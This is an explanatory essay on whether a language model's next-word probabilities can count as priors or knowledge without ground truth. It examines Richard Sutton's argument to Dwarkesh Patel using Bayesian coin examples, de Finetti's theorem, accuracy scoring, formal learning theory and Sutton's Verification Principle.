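# Whether an AI system's predictions can count as knowledge or priors without ground truth

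## What is the dispute about, and what do its terms mean?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given what comes before it. Developers train these networks on very large collections of writing, and the resulting systems answer medical questions, write software and prove theorems. AI researchers disagree about what such a network learns from this training. Some say it acquires rough beliefs about the world that later evidence can correct, which statisticians would call priors. Others say it learns only how people write. They argue that nothing in its training makes one continuation of a sentence true and another false, so the network has nothing to know or hold beliefs about.

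Richard Sutton made the sceptical case in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Richard Sutton*, 26 September 2025). Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award and helped to found reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward.

### The exchange and the argument

Patel proposed in *Richard Sutton* that imitating human text gives a model a good prior, meaning a sense of reasonable ways to approach a problem. With that prior, the model gets some answers right, and developers can then train it on the results of its own attempts. The prior matters because reward can strengthen only what a system already does occasionally. If one attempt in a hundred solves a problem, a thousand attempts yield about ten successes to learn from. A network that starts from random numbers will probably yield none.

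Sutton rejected the first step of the proposal. "To be a prior for something, there has to be a real thing," he said, and he could find no such thing in a language model. His argument can be stated as the following premises.

1. A prior is an initial belief about what is true.
2. There is a truth to hold beliefs about only where something settles what is right.
3. Nothing settles what a language model should say.
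4. Therefore a language model has no prior, and no prior knowledge.

He defended premise 3 by pointing to ordinary use, in which a model produces a reply and gets no feedback about what the right reply would have been. In his view, it could not get such feedback because it has no goal, and without a goal no reply is better than any other.

Patel objected that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to say next and get a prediction. Sutton agreed that the model would answer, but denied that the answer was a prediction "in the substantive sense", because the model would not be surprised if the user said something else and would not change as a result. Patel gave two examples of models changing. A model working through a mathematics problem will sometimes drop an approach halfway and try another, and training on next-word prediction is itself predicting what comes next and updating on the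 surprise. Sutton replied to the training example that the next word is an action, something the model should say, and so gives no information about how the world will respond.

That answer exposes a gap in the numbered argument. Premise 3 is about what a model should *say*, but a belief that it will rain is about the weather. Somebody could agree that no reply is ever the right one and still think that the model has a view about rain. To get from premise 3 to the conclusion, Sutton needs a further claim, that a language model predicts nothing apart from what to say. His remarks on surprise are meant to supply that claim. On his account, a real prediction exposes the system to an outcome and changes the system when the outcome differs from what it predicted. He therefore has two complaints, that there is no right answer and that the model is not corrected, and they need separate evidence.

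### Two sources of ground truth

Ground truth is whatever a prediction is compared with to say whether it was right. Sutton names two places where it can come from.

For actions, ground truth comes from reward, a number that a system receives after it acts and is trained to increase. Richard Sutton told Dwarkesh Patel that in reinforcement learning, the right thing to do is "the thing that gets you reward". He also called the choice of reward arbitrary. A chess program's reward is winning, and a squirrel's may have to do with nuts. Which action is right therefore depends on the reward that a person or evolution has already set.

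For predictions, ground truth comes from what happens next. Sutton called this "an even simpler case", in which you predict and then see what happens. A forecast of rain can turn out wrong even if no one has chosen a goal.

Sutton kept these apart again later in the interview, when he described the kind of system he would like to build. Its policy picks actions, its value function estimates how well things are going, its perception component works out the current situation, and its model of the world predicts what will follow from an action. The world model covers more than physics. Sutton's example was Patel's idea of how to get from California to Edmonton, where they recorded the interview. He said the world model is "not learned from reward". The system learns it from everything it senses, of which reward is a small but crucial part.

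By Sutton's own account, then, knowledge does not require reward. A system with no reward would still have ground truth for its predictions if it predicted events, observed them and corrected itself. If language models lack goals, it follows at most that there is no right action for them. The charge that they lack knowledge has to rest on the separate claim that they never observe outcomes, or never learn from them. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) had already tied what an AI system can know to what it can verify for itself. He tends to make the two charges together. 金 (2026), in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, reported that Sutton, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, listed the limits of language models as a lack of goals and reward, and difficulty in confirming facts on their own.

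### What the training stages supply

Whether a language model ever meets an outcome depends on how developers train it, and they do so in stages.

The first stage is pretraining. A program splits a large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and runs them through the network in order. At each point, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary being the next one. In an invented example, after the words "Tomorrow in Edmonton it will", the network gives 30% to "rain", 25% to "snow", 20% to "be", and the rest to many thousands of other tokens. The program then compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. If that token is "snow", the loss is the negative natural logarithm of 0.25, about 1.39. If the network had given "snow" 90%, the loss would have been about 0.11. The program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine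 its output, to make "snow" more likely in that context, and moves on to the next token. After an enormous number of these steps, the developers have a base model.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. He describes the other methods of modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Developers can score a base model on text they kept out of its training. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) discusses such scores from OpenAI on unseen computer code, for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased successor, and concludes that progress in pretraining has not levelled off.

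Patel was right that during pretraining there is a standard for each prediction, and that the network changes when a prediction misses it. Sutton replied that the standard disappears afterwards, because the model learns from training data, which "will never be available during its normal life". When a user types half a sentence to a finished model, there is no original text to correct the model's continuation.

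In post-training, which comes between pretraining and use, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, human ratings or rewards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvements to techniques applied after the initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks and letting it use more computing power while it produces an answer. Ratings come from people who read and judge the model's replies, while rewards may come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs the model's code. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver and Sutton object to relying on ratings because the rater judges an action without seeing its consequences. They want "grounded" rewards, which measure those consequences.

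Post-training complicates premise 3. A model rewarded for correct proofs has something that settles what it should write, at least when it is writing proofs. Sutton more or less accepted this when Patel raised the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, saying that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof. But he set mathematics aside as computation, closer to planning than to learning. He contrasted it with the empirical world, where a system has to learn consequences because nobody can derive them from assumptions.

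A model's weights usually stay fixed after release, but its predictions still change with the text it receives, which researchers call in-context learning. Sutton gives in-context learning little credit in the interview. However, a footnote in his paper with Silver defines learning by trial and error to include adapting "by any means", for example by updating the weights or by adapting in context to feedback from the environment. A model with fixed weights that reads an error message and tries something else would seem to meet that definition for as long as the conversation lasts.

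### Three senses of "ground truth"

The phrase "ground truth" covers at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Suppose that "tomorrow" in the Edmonton sentence is 3 October. Whether rain falls on the city that day is a fact, even if nobody checks. The airport gauge may record two millimetres, or nothing because the shower passed to the north, and its reading is an observed outcome. A clerk then enters "rain" for that date in a dataset, copying it from the gauge's log or a newspaper. That word is a label, which a training program compares with a prediction. The fact, the observed outcome and the label usually agree. But a shower that misses the gauge leaves a fact with no matching observation, and a clerk's mistake can put a false label on a day that the gauge recorded correctly.

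In pretraining, the label is the next token in the document. It is always correct about which token comes next in that document, but it may not reliably answer other questions. When the network gives "rain" a probability of 30%, that could be the probability of any of three things.

| What the 30% might be about | Is there a truth? | Who can check it? | Does the model learn from the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
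| The next word in this document | Yes, the word on the page | The training program | Yes, during pretraining |
| What a typical speaker would say | Yes, once someone specifies which speakers | Anyone who samples enough of them | Indirectly, over many documents |
| Whether it rains in Edmonton that day | Yes | Anyone with a gauge, once the day comes | Only if the weather reaches it through later text or further training |

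These can easily differ. If a novelist writes "snow" about a fictional October day, the document's next word is "snow" regardless of the actual weather. A typical speaker may prefer "be cold", which doesn't indicate whether it will rain. The word "tomorrow" adds another difficulty, because the day it refers to depends on when the sentence was written. In a newspaper from 1998, it refers to a day whose weather was recorded long ago, but if a user types the same sentence tonight, nobody can check the weather yet.

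The table's columns separate three questions: whether there is a truth, whether anyone can check it, and whether the system itself can check it and learn from the result. In his reply to Patel, Sutton moves from the third question to the first within a few sentences. He first says that the model will get no feedback about the right thing to say, which concerns what the system can check. He then concludes, "There isn't any truth", which concerns the facts. In the example of rain in Edmonton, he may be right about the feedback, but his conclusion is false, because whether it rains does not depend on whether a language model can check.

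Sutton can fairly reply that he was talking about the right thing to *say*, where the step from "no goal" to "no truth" is much more plausible. If nothing counts as success in a conversation, perhaps there is no fact about which reply is best. The step fails only when someone extends it from replies to the things that replies are about. The extension is easy to miss in Premise 2 because "settles" can mean either *makes it the case*, as the rain does, or *lets somebody find out*, as the gauge does.

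### What a prior is, and how Sutton uses the word

In probability theory, a credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability. A prior is a credence held before a given piece of evidence arrives, and a posterior is the revised credence after that evidence is taken into account. For example, a prior of 30% for rain in Edmonton is equivalent to odds of 3 to 7. If the barometer then drops, and such drops are twice as common before wet days as before dry ones, the odds double to 6 to 7, so the posterior is about 46%.

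By this definition, a prior need not be accurate or well founded. Someone who gave rain a 30% chance had a prior even if the day stayed dry. Knowledge must be true, so nobody can know that it rained on a dry day. Sutton uses "prior" and "prior knowledge" interchangeably, so an argument against the second can look like an argument against the first. He describes prior knowledge as "a hint or an initial belief about what the truth is", which fits a prior better than it fits knowledge. Patel used "prior" differently, to mean a starting tendency to try some approaches before others. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel later granted that next-word prediction is not ground truth and argued from how useful that starting tendency is.

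Sutton's own usage has varied too. Five months before the interview, Silver and Sutton credited language models with "strong priors from human data", which they said had reduced developers' need for exploration, the practice of trying unfamiliar actions to see what results. They thought the field had given up too much in exchange, and they called for exploration that finds behaviour "radically different from human priors". But they still treated the priors as real and useful. When Patel described language models in much the same way in the September 2025 interview, Sutton rejected that description.

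The two can be reconciled if "priors" refers to inherited habits of behaviour in the April paper and to beliefs about a truth in the September interview, which may well be what Sutton had in mind. This does not fully remove the difficulty, because in the interview he also explained how habits can become priors in the stricter sense. He told Patel that where there is a reward, there is a definition of the right thing to do, so there can be prior knowledge of it, including "knowledge provided by people", which the system can then check. Patel proposed taking a model trained on what people wrote and then giving it experience to learn from. If that experience includes reward, the model's inherited habits seem to qualify as prior knowledge by Sutton's test.

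Sutton's statements in 2026 had a different emphasis. In July he told another audience in Shanghai that AI researchers should leave agents to discover things for themselves. 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, summed up the talk as a call for superintelligence to shed human "prior biases", which makes priors sound harmful, though the wording is the reporter's. In August, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he spoke more favorably of prior knowledge. He said that there is nothing wrong with it, that it and learning "should be friends", and that whatever a mind learns today becomes its prior knowledge tomorrow. He presented this as his long-standing view, and his earlier writing supports that. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) wrote that using human knowledge and using more computation "need not run counter to each other", and complained only that in practice they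 tend to.

Sutton's main objection to language models in the August conversation was that they stop learning. Their makers put "all this knowledge" into the system, he told Sequoia Capital, and then the weights never change. He also said that people made sure during post-training that this knowledge was correct, then froze the result. He was speaking loosely on a podcast, and it would be unfair to hold him to every word. But this complaint differs from the one he made to Patel, because knowledge that people can check and correct has to be right or wrong about something.

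## Must the truth behind a prior be one that can be checked?

Sutton links having a prior to having some way of finding out whether it was right. Statistical practice is a good test of this link because statisticians routinely hold priors about quantities they will never observe. The textbook example is a coin's probability of landing heads.

### A coin whose bias nobody sees

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising a credence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

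P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the prior, and P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is the posterior. The likelihood, P(E | H), is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the posteriors of all the rival hypotheses add up to 1.

Suppose Ana has a coin with an unknown probability θ of landing heads. She starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She then gets seven heads in ten tosses. For a given θ, the probability of the exact sequence she saw is θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Because her prior is uniform, her posterior is proportional to this expression. The area under its curve from 0 to 1 is 1/1,320, and dividing by that area gives her posterior distribution, which peaks at 0.7. The probability that the next toss is heads is the average of θ over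 this distribution, which is 8/12, or about 67%. In general, after h heads in n tosses, a uniform prior gives (h + 1)/(n + 2).

Ana sees the tosses but not the coin's bias, θ. More tosses will narrow her posterior, but nobody will ever check her prior against the true value of θ. If a prior required a truth that somebody could eventually inspect, her uniform distribution would not be a prior, and the standard first lesson in Bayesian statistics would be wrong.

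Someone on Sutton's side could reply that Ana's prior was always about the tosses, and that the bias is only a convenient way to describe that prior. A theorem supports this position.

### De Finetti's case for events that someone can settle

The theorem comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, whose best-known statement of his views is *La prévision* (1937). He was answering the positivists, who wanted every meaningful statement to correspond to something observable. According to *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010), he defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance would pay or accept 30 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if it rains.

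The definition also explains why credences should obey the laws of probability. Someone who prices a ticket on rain at 60 cents and a ticket on a dry day at 60 cents would buy both from an opponent for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays a dollar, so the buyer loses 20 cents whatever the weather.

A ticket like this makes sense only if somebody can eventually decide whether to pay. Nobody could ever settle a bet on θ, so Ana has no probability for it under de Finetti's definition. Sutton told Patel something similar. In his view, knowledge consists of statements about a system's stream of experience, such as what will follow an action, and the system can test them against that stream.

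De Finetti still had to account for priors like Ana's, and he did so with his representation theorem. Call a sequence of tosses exchangeable, for a given person, if their probability for any finite run depends only on how many heads and tails it contains and not on their order. Heads-heads-tails then has the same probability as tails-heads-heads. De Finetti proved that if someone regards an endless sequence as exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that

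P(a particular run of n tosses with h heads) = ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dμ(θ).

The right-hand side is what a person would calculate if they believed in a fixed, unknown bias θ and had the prior μ over it. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) describes exchangeable beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. But the person only needed to start with prices for bets on runs of tosses. The bias and its prior are derived mathematically from those prices, and anyone who dislikes unobservable quantities can treat them as shorthand for the prices.

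Under Ana's uniform prior, the formula gives her particular sequence a probability of 1/1,320. Seven heads can fall among ten tosses in 120 different orders, so her prior probability of getting seven heads was 120/1,320, or 1/11. She gave the same 1/11 to every other number of heads from zero to ten. For someone who thinks that order is irrelevant, "every bias is equally likely" amounts to "every count of heads is equally likely, however many tosses there are". People can bet on the counts in the second statement and settle the bets by tossing the coin. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) uses the name "predictivism" for this approach, in which a forecaster has a single probability distribution over observations and no separate prior over parameters.

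One weak point of the reduction is that it requires an infinite sequence. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* notes that the result fails for finite ones. If a bag holds one red ball and one black ball and both are drawn, red-black and black-red each have probability one half, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent tosses can rule out both red-red and black-black, because ruling out red-red requires the probability of red to be 0, and ruling out black-black requires it to be 1. A follower of de Finetti must therefore have opinions about a sequence that nobody will finish observing, although each bet concerns only a finite part of it.

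The other weak point is exchangeability. It would be a poor assumption about rain in Edmonton, where wet days come in spells. The obvious reason to accept it for a coin is that the coin has a fixed bias and the tosses do not affect one another. But that reason relies on a belief about the unobservable bias, and the theorem was supposed to make such beliefs unnecessary.

### Why a prior needs a connection to data

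Statisticians have reached a similar requirement without relying on bets. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue in *The prior can generally only be understood in the context of the likelihood* that a probability distribution becomes a prior only when paired with a likelihood, an account of how the data arise. They recommend judging a prior by the data it would lead one to expect.

Gelman and colleagues' main example is a published claim that beautiful parents have more daughters. In a survey of about 3,000 people, the most attractive respondents had girls 8 percentage points more often than the rest, with a standard error of 3.3 points. With a uniform prior on the true difference, the probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls is 99.2%. But the share of girls among births is stable at around 48.5%, and the known differences between groups are mostly half a point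 or less. They therefore tried a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, which reduced the best estimate to 0.007 points and the probability of any positive difference to about 53%.

The uniform prior implied that large differences between groups were common, even though it seemed to assume nothing. Birth records contradict that implication, so researchers could have found the fault before the survey began, although nobody can observe the "true difference" directly.

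Gelman and colleagues also describe priors that data can never fully correct. In one model of a randomly varying curve, taking measurements closer and closer together determines a combination of the curve's variability and its range, but not either quantity separately. However many measurements are taken, the prior still affects the posterior for each quantity. Gelman and colleagues advise researchers to choose sensible priors using what they know of the subject, rather than concluding that beliefs about these quantities are empty.

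This requirement is weaker than Sutton's. The probability of some possible data has to depend on which hypothesis is true. Those data need not be enough to settle which one is true, and nobody has to have collected them.

### Accuracy does not depend on an observer

The philosophers James Joyce and Richard Pettigrew judge credences by their closeness to the truth, so their approach doesn't depend on betting. Pettigrew sets it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011). It starts from what Joyce called gradational accuracy, which means that a credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. A popular measure, the Brier score, gives a credence p a penalty of (1 − p)² if the proposition is true and p² if it is false. A 30% credence in rain gets a penalty of 0.49 if it rains and 0.09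 if it stays dry. The penalty depends on the credence and the weather, whether or not anyone checks if it rained.

The person who gave 60% to rain and 60% to a dry day gets a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Giving 50% to each would have been more accurate in both cases, with a total of 0.50. According to the general theorem, for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, some lawful set is more accurate in every possible state of the world. No set is more accurate than a lawful one in every state. The theorem covers every continuous, strictly proper measure of accuracy. "Strictly proper" means that someone with a 30% credence expects 30% to score better than any other number. The logarithmic loss used in pretraining also has this property.

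This argument reaches de Finetti's conclusion without his tickets, but it depends on how one measures accuracy. Suppose that exactly one of three propositions is true, and that the penalty is the plain distance from the truth, without squaring. A credence of one third in each then gets a penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while a credence of zero in all three, which is absurd, gets a penalty of only 1. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, Pettigrew reviews several attempts to justify excluding this measure. He reports Patrick Maher's objection that Joyce's original defence supported only a weaker condition than the one the proof needs. This is a real gap in the case for obeying the laws of probability, but it matters less here because the rival measures all compare credences with what is true, not with what somebody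 has recorded.

A credence about the unrecorded past can respond to evidence, and there is a fact for it to match, even if nobody ever finds out the answer. For example, nobody recorded whether it rained on 3 October 1400 on the stretch of river where Edmonton now stands. Someone who knows the region's climate might put the chance at 30%, and evidence of an unusually wet autumn should raise that figure by Bayes' theorem.

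A follower of de Finetti might say that the 30% is the price a person would set if an infallible witness were going to announce the result. But the witness could only announce what had happened, so there must already be a fact about the weather. A stricter follower could deny that there is any such fact. But if the airport's log for a particular day burned before anyone read it, and no other trace of the weather survived, the strict view would have the odd consequence that the fire destroyed the fact about that day's weather.

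Betting also measures something slightly different from belief when a question may never be settled. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, point out that prediction markets need a fixed criterion for paying out. Without one, traders often forecast whether somebody will prove the claim rather than whether it is true. A ticket on rain in 1400 might sell for almost nothing because proof is unlikely to turn up, so the low price would reveal little about the weather.

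*Preference for Verifiability* (2025) builds the same gap into a theory of choice. In one of its examples, a firm gets a good result in a certain state of the world, but it cannot prove its success because the only certificate it can obtain shows that either that state or another one holds. In the theory, the firm maximises expected value when it can prove every consequence, but may choose differently when it cannot. People can have good reasons to avoid bets that they could win without being paid, but those reasons don't affect whether the underlying claim is true.

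### What "can be checked" means

Kevin Kelly and other philosophers who work on formal learning theory have defined checking precisely. They imagine an inquirer who watches an endless sequence of observations, with each hypothesis either correct or incorrect on each complete sequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), a hypothesis is verifiable if, whenever it is correct, some finite number of observations will establish it. It is refutable if, whenever it is incorrect, some finite number of observations will rule it out. Four claims about an endless run of tosses show that a hypothesis can have one of these properties without the other.

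| Claim | If true, will finitely many tosses establish it? | If false, will finitely many tosses overturn it? |
|---|---|---|
| The next toss is heads | Yes, after one toss | Yes, after one toss |
| Some toss is heads | Yes, at the first head | No, a head could always come later |
| Every toss is heads | No, a tail could always come later | Yes, at the first tail |
| The limiting frequency of heads is one half | No | No |

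The limiting frequency is the number that the proportion of heads approaches as the tosses continue. Whatever the first million tosses are, the limiting frequency is one half if heads and tails alternate forever afterward, and 1 if every later toss is heads. Since any beginning is compatible with any limit, no finite run can establish or overturn a claim that the limit has a particular value.

These definitions only work if a claim can be true whether or not it can be checked. If we call "every toss is heads" unverifiable, we allow that it could be correct without any finite evidence establishing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this use of the term with that of the logical empiricists, who wanted to use verifiability to separate meaningful claims from meaningless ones. Learning theorists use verifiability to work out what kind of success an inquirer can hope for.

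An inquirer can arrive at the truth without ever being certain of it. Someone who guesses that a coin will land heads on every toss, and drops the guess at the first tail, will end up permanently right whatever the coin does. If no tail ever comes, they will never be certain that they are right. A sceptic who refuses to go beyond the evidence does worse, because if every toss is heads, the sceptic never reaches an answer.

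Claims about frequencies are harder to check. *Epistemology, Reliable Inquiry and Topology* (Schulte and Juhl 1996) considers a coin whose limiting frequency of heads must be either one quarter or three quarters. An inquirer who always picks the value closer to the proportion so far will eventually settle on the right one, although no run of tosses ever rules out the other. But if any frequency is possible, no method is guaranteed to settle whether it is one half. An argument adapted from one that Schulte and Juhl use for another question shows why. Suppose a demon controls the coin. It holds the proportion of heads near one half until the method's answer is "one half", then lets the proportion drift up to 0.6 until the answer changes. It then goes back to one half, then up to 0.55, and so on in ever smaller swings, waiting each time for the answer to change. If the answer keeps changing,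 the true limit is one half and the method never settles on it. If the answer stops changing, the demon keeps the proportion where it is, and the final answer is wrong.

Whether someone can check a claim depends on what else they take to be possible, as well as on the claim. If the tosses are independent and the coin's bias is fixed, some tests of whether the coin is fair have a probability of giving the right answer that approaches 100% as the tosses accumulate. If Ana knew that her coin had either two heads or two tails, a single toss landing heads would verify "every toss is heads".

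Requiring a truth that can be checked causes trouble for Sutton's own favoured systems. An agent that predicts a single event can check its prediction completely by watching for the event. But if it estimates that an action brings a reward 70% of the time, no finite experience will prove or disprove that frequency. If priors required truths that a system could conclusively check, a reinforcement learner would have no priors about its average reward either. Sutton would presumably answer that experience tests such estimates well enough, because a long run of failures would make 70% very hard to believe. That is reasonable, but "testing" then means only that observations can raise or lower a credence, which a likelihood already lets them do.

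### When different priors converge

The choice of prior might stop mattering once there is enough evidence, even if nobody can check the prior directly. This idea goes back at least to de Finetti. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, says it became popular because it gives subjective probabilities an element of objectivity.

Ben, unlike Ana, starts out as confident that the coin is roughly fair as if he had already seen 100 heads and 100 tails. After seven heads in ten tosses, Ana puts the chance of another head at 67% and Ben puts it at 51%. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, Ana is at 70% and Ben is at 67%. After 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, both are at 70% to the nearest percentage point.

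In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result, which covers forecasts of the whole remaining future and not only of the next toss. It measures the gap between two forecasters as the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same future event. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines this gap as the total variation distance. The theorem requires Ana's beliefs to be absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's, which means that she gives zero probability to every event that Ben gives zero. Ana must then be certain (assign probability 1) that the gap between their forecasts will shrink to zero as they watch the same tosses.

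Suppose the condition fails because Ben now gives a probability of one half to the coin having two heads, and otherwise agrees with Ana. Ana's uniform prior gives n heads in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), so it gives an endless run of heads a probability of zero. After the coin lands heads ten times, Ben's credence that every later toss will be heads is 11/12. Ana's is still zero, and no number of heads will raise it. As the heads continue, they will agree more and more closely about the next toss, but Ben's credence in an endless run will approach one while Ana's stays at zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for this kind of merging.

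Ana was nevertheless certain that she and Ben would converge. Ben gives some probability to everything she gives some probability to, so the theorem applies from her side. It does not apply from Ben's side, because he gives a probability of one half to an endless run of heads, which Ana has ruled out. If the coin has two heads, Ana's certainty was misplaced, and she could not have learned this by examining her own prior.

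Joseph Doob's convergence theorem, which *Deceptive Credences* (2020) discusses for a coin of unknown bias, has the same limitation. A Bayesian gives probability 1 to the claim that her credence in any such hypothesis about the sequence will eventually converge on the truth. Ana does so too, even though her credence in "every toss is heads" would stay at zero if it were true, because she gives that case no probability. Theorems of this kind cannot certify a prior in advance, because the probability of convergence comes from the prior itself.

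Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, avoids this circularity by returning to bets. A player called Sceptic bets play money against two forecasters at the prices they announce, and may never go into debt. Vovk proves that Sceptic has a strategy which ensures that either the two sets of forecasts converge or Sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit, which discredits that forecaster.

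With the two-headed coin, Ana is the one who goes broke. After ten heads, she will sell Sceptic a ticket for 10 cents that pays a dollar if the next 99 tosses are all heads. After those 99 heads, she will sell a similar ticket on the next 990 tosses for the same price. Both tickets pay, and each round multiplies Sceptic's stake by ten. The tosses count against Ana regardless of her opinion of herself.

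However, Sceptic can discredit Ana only after the tosses have happened, and the theorem sets no deadline. The wait can be long. In the survey of parents, 3,000 respondents were too few to outweigh the choice of prior. Vovk gives the example of two forecasters who never learn any outcomes and never revise their forecasts. Sceptic has no outcomes to bet on, so its capital stays where it started and the two can disagree for ever without either being discredited. This is the best support for Sutton in this literature, because it shows that a bad prior can't be detected without observations. Even so, one of the two forecasters may be much closer to the truth than the other.

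### Which of Sutton's premises survive

Sutton's first premise, that a prior is an initial belief about what is true, holds with an addition. A prior has to be about something that can be true or false, and it has to come with some account of how evidence would bear on it. A set of numbers that adds up to 1 is not a prior unless it meets both conditions.

His second premise is that there is a truth to hold beliefs about only where something settles what is right. This is defensible if "settles" means *makes it true*. If it means *lets somebody find out*, the premise would rule out beliefs about the rain in 1400, the bias of a coin and the average reward of an action, and there is no good reason to accept that. It is true, more narrowly, that a forecaster whose prior is wrong will not discover the mistake without observing something that the prior made improbable. But a forecaster can have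 a prior without ever making such an observation.

The third premise concerns only what a language model should output, so no result about coins can decide it. To reach his conclusion from that premise, Sutton would have to show that a model's probabilities are not about anything true or false, or that evidence has no bearing on them.

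## Must a system be able to verify what it knows?

Ana can hold a prior about a coin's bias even if nobody will ever check it, but knowledge may require more. In *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), Sutton proposed a "Verification Principle", under which a machine can build and maintain knowledge "only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself". He wrote this long before large language models existed, and his complaint that they cannot confirm facts on their own is still based on this principle.

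### What Sutton wanted systems to check

One of his examples was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue chose moves by searching through the positions that could follow. If it found that a move was bound to produce a good position, it had confirmed that the move was good without a person's help. Many earlier programmers had instead written in advice about which moves suit which kinds of position. There were too many kinds of position, pieces of advice interfered with one another, and the programs needed constant repair.

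Even Deep Blue checked only part of the knowledge it used. It could not search to the end of a game, so it scored the positions it reached with a function that people had tuned, and it never tested that function. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, assessed and improved its own scoring function. Programmers can also write down exactly what each chess move does to the board, but they cannot do this for most of life. Sutton gave the examples of predicting whether Leslie will be in her office if he takes a bagel there and how long he will need to drive to work.

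Sutton put Cyc, Doug Lenat's project to write down general knowledge in a database, at the other extreme. Such a database may contain the statement "Birds have wings", but it has no way to verify this. Sutton's slogan was "Never program anything bigger than your head", because he expected these systems to stay brittle and to grow no larger than people could monitor, since people have to find and correct their mistakes.

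In an essay dated one day earlier, Sutton (2001) described what a system needs to check something for itself. A robot with a visual chair detector relies on people to say which things are chairs. If the robot can also try to sit down and measure whether it succeeded, it can correct the detector without help. He admitted that this takes a lot of work. "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor" takes one line to write, but to verify it, a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, opening doors and recognising the lunchroom, and a separate test of whether it has arrived.

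### Keeping knowledge and having it

The essays contain two claims that are easy to confuse. The engineering claim is that a system that cannot check its own knowledge will depend on people to keep that knowledge correct. The philosophical claim is that a system does not know what it cannot check.

Sutton argued for the engineering claim. Brittle programs, the labour of upkeep and the limits of human attention are reasons to want self-checking systems, but none of them shows that an unchecked belief isn't knowledge. His wording in 2001 suggests he thought an unchecked belief could be knowledge. A robot that took something for a doorway and then could not get through did not learn from the failure, yet he wrote that the robots of the time had "extensive grounded knowledge, but still no way of verifying almost any of it".

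*The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, a later set of lecture slides by Sutton, lists "Joe Biden is president of the US" as a typical piece of knowledge about the world. Someone who read this in a newspaper in 2023 and then moved to a cabin with no news would have known it for a while. In January 2025 it stopped being true, so they stopped knowing it, and they had no way to notice. Their isolation explains why they could not keep the knowledge, but it doesn't show that they never had it.

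A language model whose weights stopped changing in 2024 has the same problem with upkeep, unless somebody gives it newer text. Sutton was right that people would have to do much of this work, but he was less right about size. Language models store far more than anyone could read, because a training program corrects them automatically. But that program compares the model's output with the next word of a document, and the document may be wrong or out of date.

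### Knowledge as prediction of experience

Sutton and other reinforcement-learning researchers later built systems whose knowledge consists entirely of things the systems themselves can check. The slides sum up the idea as "to know is to predict experience", where experience means the sensations and actions of an agent's ordinary life.

Sutton also gives an argument for it in the slides. An agent gets information about the world only through its sensors and affects the world only through its actions, so it knows the world only through experience. He concludes that everything we know about the world is "a fact about our experience". This doesn't follow, because an astronomer who learns about Jupiter's moons only through a telescope still learns facts about the moons, not about the telescope. Sutton sees "quite a gap" between "The Eiffel tower is in Paris" and a prediction that a certain pixel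 will be blue in three steps. He thinks researchers should try to close this gap, because an agent could then learn and verify facts about the world from its own experience.

The basic tool of this research is the general value function. Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022), in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, explain that three choices fix what such a function predicts:

- a signal C, which can be reward or any other number available to the agent;
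- a policy π, the way of behaving that the prediction assumes;
- a discount γ, usually between 0 and 1, which sets how much later values of the signal count.

If C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the signal's values one, two and three steps from now, the function's value for an observation o is

v(o) = E[C₁ + γC₂ + γ²C₃ + …],

where E is the average over what might happen if the agent starts from o and behaves according to π.

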